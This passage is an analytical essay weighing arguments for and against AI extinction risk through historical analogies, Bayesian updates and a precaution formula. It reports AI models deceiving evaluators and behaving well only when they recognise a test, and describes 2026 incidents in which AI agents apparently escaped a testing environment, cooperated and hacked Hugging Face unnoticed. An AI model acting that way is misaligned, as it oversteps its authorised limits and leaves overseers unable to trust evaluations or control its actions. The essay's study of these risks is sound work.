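*Warnings* also mentions alarms about disasters that did not happen, including the "population bomb", a prediction that famines would increase from the 1970s, and the fear that computers would break down when the year changed to 2000. Bayesian Investor doubts that the book's advice would prevent similar mistakes. The alarm about computers is weaker evidence for sceptics than the one about famines, because companies and governments spent heavily on repairs before 2000, and the quiet New Year may show that the repairs worked. An alarm about AI that led to effective precautions would also look false afterwards.

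Broad and Metz also argue that hostile states have probably had anthrax for years without wiping anyone out, in large part because of deterrence. That is reassuring about human attackers, who fear retaliation, but it is unclear whether deterrence would work on software.

### How each side explains the other's error

Coxon says the companies behave as they do because they are in a race that each wants to win. He also says that executives express fear in private but choose sensible phrases for the press. This explanation is general, but an anonymous ballot could test part of it, as it could have tested Späth's remark about his fellow obstetricians. AI Impacts' surveys are close to such a ballot for researchers and show widespread concern, but they don't show what executives believe.

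Sceptics offer general explanations too. Some of those whom TVW describes think that talk of doom draws attention away from present harms and may lead to rules that favour the largest companies. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones that they don't understand or control. He is probably right, but people would also fear a new technology that really was dangerous. Two facts also count against the suspicion that the companies use doom as marketing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement were independent of industry. And Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, an expensive step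 if the warnings were only marketing.

Sceptics have also identified specific faults. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that no data support the industry's percentages. Anyone can check this by asking how Hubinger or Hinton calculated 10%, and the fault is real, since Hinton himself says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. But as with the first Mayo trial, one has to correct the fault and see what remains. Without the percentages, the risk is unknown but not necessarily small, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% has no better data.

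In *Will AI kill us all* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disputes the argument for an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own machinery, but only under human direction, and he thinks people who fear an explosion confuse this with a process that sustains itself. He compares the problem to creating life from simple chemicals, where chemists have made progress on many of a cell's components but cannot get them to keep each other going. He also asks which "loss function", the score that training tries to improve, could have led a machine to invent calculus.

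His distinction between assisted and self-sustaining improvement is good, and future systems will test it. The question about calculus is less convincing, because people invented calculus even though natural selection never favored people for doing it. His objection is also too narrow to support his conclusion that predictions of extinction are irresponsible, because an AI system could do great harm without redesigning itself.

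The worried side could point to a specific fault in the evidence for safety. TVW mentions reports of models that tried to deceive their evaluators in simulations. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good result is no better as evidence about the model than Palmer's stain was about the stomach. Researchers can investigate this by making tests harder to tell from ordinary use. Confirming the fault would remove a reason for confidence, but it would not show that the model would kill anyone.

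### How closely the old cases resemble this one

Childbed fever and ulcers are the weakest comparisons with AI risk. Women were dying in Vienna every month, and patients' ulcers kept coming back, so doctors could see within a year or two whether a treatment worked. Although the experts were slow to accept the answer, later patients still benefited from it. Both disputes were also about the unknown cause of a known harm, whereas people in the AI dispute disagree about whether the harm will occur at all.

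Sceptics about AI risk can make the same mistake Jeffreys made about continental drift, ruling out every possible cause because the proposed ones fail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains how hard it would be for an AI system to make and spread a deadly virus, because one step out of order can ruin the process. He may well be right about viruses, but that leaves other routes to catastrophe open, and Hinton speaks of "countless other ways".

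The same reply can protect a false claim indefinitely. Geologists who opposed drift could propose a vanished strip of land wherever the fossils required one, and a pessimist can propose another route to extinction whenever a critic rebuts the last one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes this objection, arguing that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Wegener's theory eventually met that standard because moving continents had left magnetic stripes on the sea floor that scientists could measure, but a future event has not yet left any evidence of this kind.

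Finance is the closest case to AI risk. The dissenters of 2005 warned of a rare disaster in a very profitable industry, and they could not say when it would come. Their opponents pointed to years of calm. Shin's footbridge example applies here too, because a bridge that starts to shake only with more than 160 people on it shows no sign of the problem with 100. If AI becomes dangerous only beyond some level of ability, a good safety record below that level is weak evidence about what happens above it.

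Even so, the critics of the banks had advantages that critics of AI companies lack. They could study earlier panics, such as the fall of the dollar in 1998, and they could show on paper, before any crash, that value at risk ignored the largest losses. Economists could also work out after the crash who had been right, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no one to do so. Clarke and Eddy's own comparison with the Challenger space shuttle has the same weakness, because the engineers who warned about the seals in its boosters had seen damage to those seals on earlier flights.

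### What nobody can check yet

AI risk lacks a repeatable test. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that humanity doesn't know how to safely build a system far more capable than people. He may be right, but although researchers can repeat a laboratory experiment in which a model breaks its instructions, they can't repeatedly release such a system into the world and count the failures.

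There is also no record of similar outcomes from which to calculate a rate. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, partly for this reason. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned. Humanity has never lost control to something more intelligent, and people still disagree about whether AI is comparable to earlier technologies, to the arrival of a new species, or to neither.

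The pessimists' main claim also cannot be vindicated before the harm it predicts occurs. Years without a disaster support the sceptics, but only weakly. Suppose a reader gives equal probability to two views, that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year and that it has none. Ten years without extinction multiply the odds of the first view by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so its probability falls from 50% to only 47.5%. If the danger begins only when systems pass some future threshold, the years before then provide no evidence against it.

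Parts of the argument can be settled earlier. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the experts had probably underestimated the pace of progress. Checking forecasts like this shows who understands how quickly AI is improving, but it is much less informative about whether people can control it.

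### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's researchers did not know at the time, according to Insider.gr's report on a Bloomberg article, and other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and leaders of several companies called for a slowdown.

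These events confirm some of pessimists' long-standing predictions: AI agents will sometimes pursue a goal by means that nobody authorised, they can cooperate while doing so, and their makers may fail to notice. The events also disprove the claim that such behaviour occurs only in contrived experiments. But the agents were trying to complete a task, and people could still stop them. The incidents do not show that a more capable system would try to resist being stopped, that it would succeed, or that AI will start to improve itself without help.

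How far incidents like these should change a reader's mind depends on what sceptics expected. Suppose that such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if AI was heading for catastrophe, and a 50% chance if it was not. A reader who began with a 10% estimate of catastrophe should then move to about 17%. If sceptics also expected careless companies to lose control of faulty software, and the 50% is therefore raised to 80%, the reader should move only to about 11%.

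The cancelled release and the calls for a slowdown are evidence of what the companies believe, or of what they fear from regulators and courts. If the same incidents prompted them, they are not further evidence about AI itself. A reader who treats the attack on Hugging Face, Christiano's alarm about losing control and the companies' reaction as three separate pieces of evidence may be counting the attack three times.

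### Precaution without belief

Braun washed his hands for years while denying that Semmelweis was right. Whatever his reasons, this was sensible. A precaution is worth taking when:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, r is the share of the danger that the precaution removes, L is the loss if nobody acts, and C is the cost of the precaution. In 1848 Clinic 1 admitted 3,556 women. On the least favourable comparison, handwashing saved about three in every hundred, or 107 women a year. A professor who thought there was a 5% chance that it worked should still have expected it to save about five lives a year. Washing took some chlorine solution and a few minutes of everyone's time. Very little evidence was therefore enough to justify it, even though the professors needed good evidence before they accepted the theory.

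Some precautions against AI risk are similarly cheap. Companies can isolate their tests properly, monitor their agents and let outsiders inspect the results. LeCun and Hinton could both support these measures without agreeing on the odds of extinction, because each measure also helps against ordinary accidents and crime.

A long halt to the most advanced research, by contrast, would delay any medical and economic benefits, and President Trump objects that it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Its effect on the risk is also uncertain, since a halt in one country might achieve little if others carried on. Semmelweis's remedy was simple, so his opponents had only to decide whether the danger was real, whereas people who agree about p for AI can still disagree completely about r and C.

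Many institutions already act on modest probabilities. IDM notes that many official risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the most they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. A reader of Hanania's article commented that estimates of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy. Another pointed out that some people may be optimistic because they expect governments to regulate AI, in which case citing their optimism as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

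The formula has a weakness when the possible loss is enormous, because it seems to justify almost any expense to prevent any end of the world that someone can describe. With 8.3 billion lives at stake, a precaution that lowers a 1% risk to 0.9% saves 8.3 million lives on average. Precautions can also do harm. Fear of overpopulation helped justify India's forced sterilisations in the 1970s, and LeCun's worry about centralised control applies to some proposals for making AI safe. An expensive or coercive measure therefore needs a much stronger case for p than handwashing did.

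The adviser who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine in 1976 suggested a middle course: pay for preparations, but wait for clearer signs before doing anything drastic. For AI, this would mean building the ability to halt development quickly and deciding in advance which test results would trigger a halt. This approach works only if the signs appear early enough to act on, which Yudkowsky doubts.
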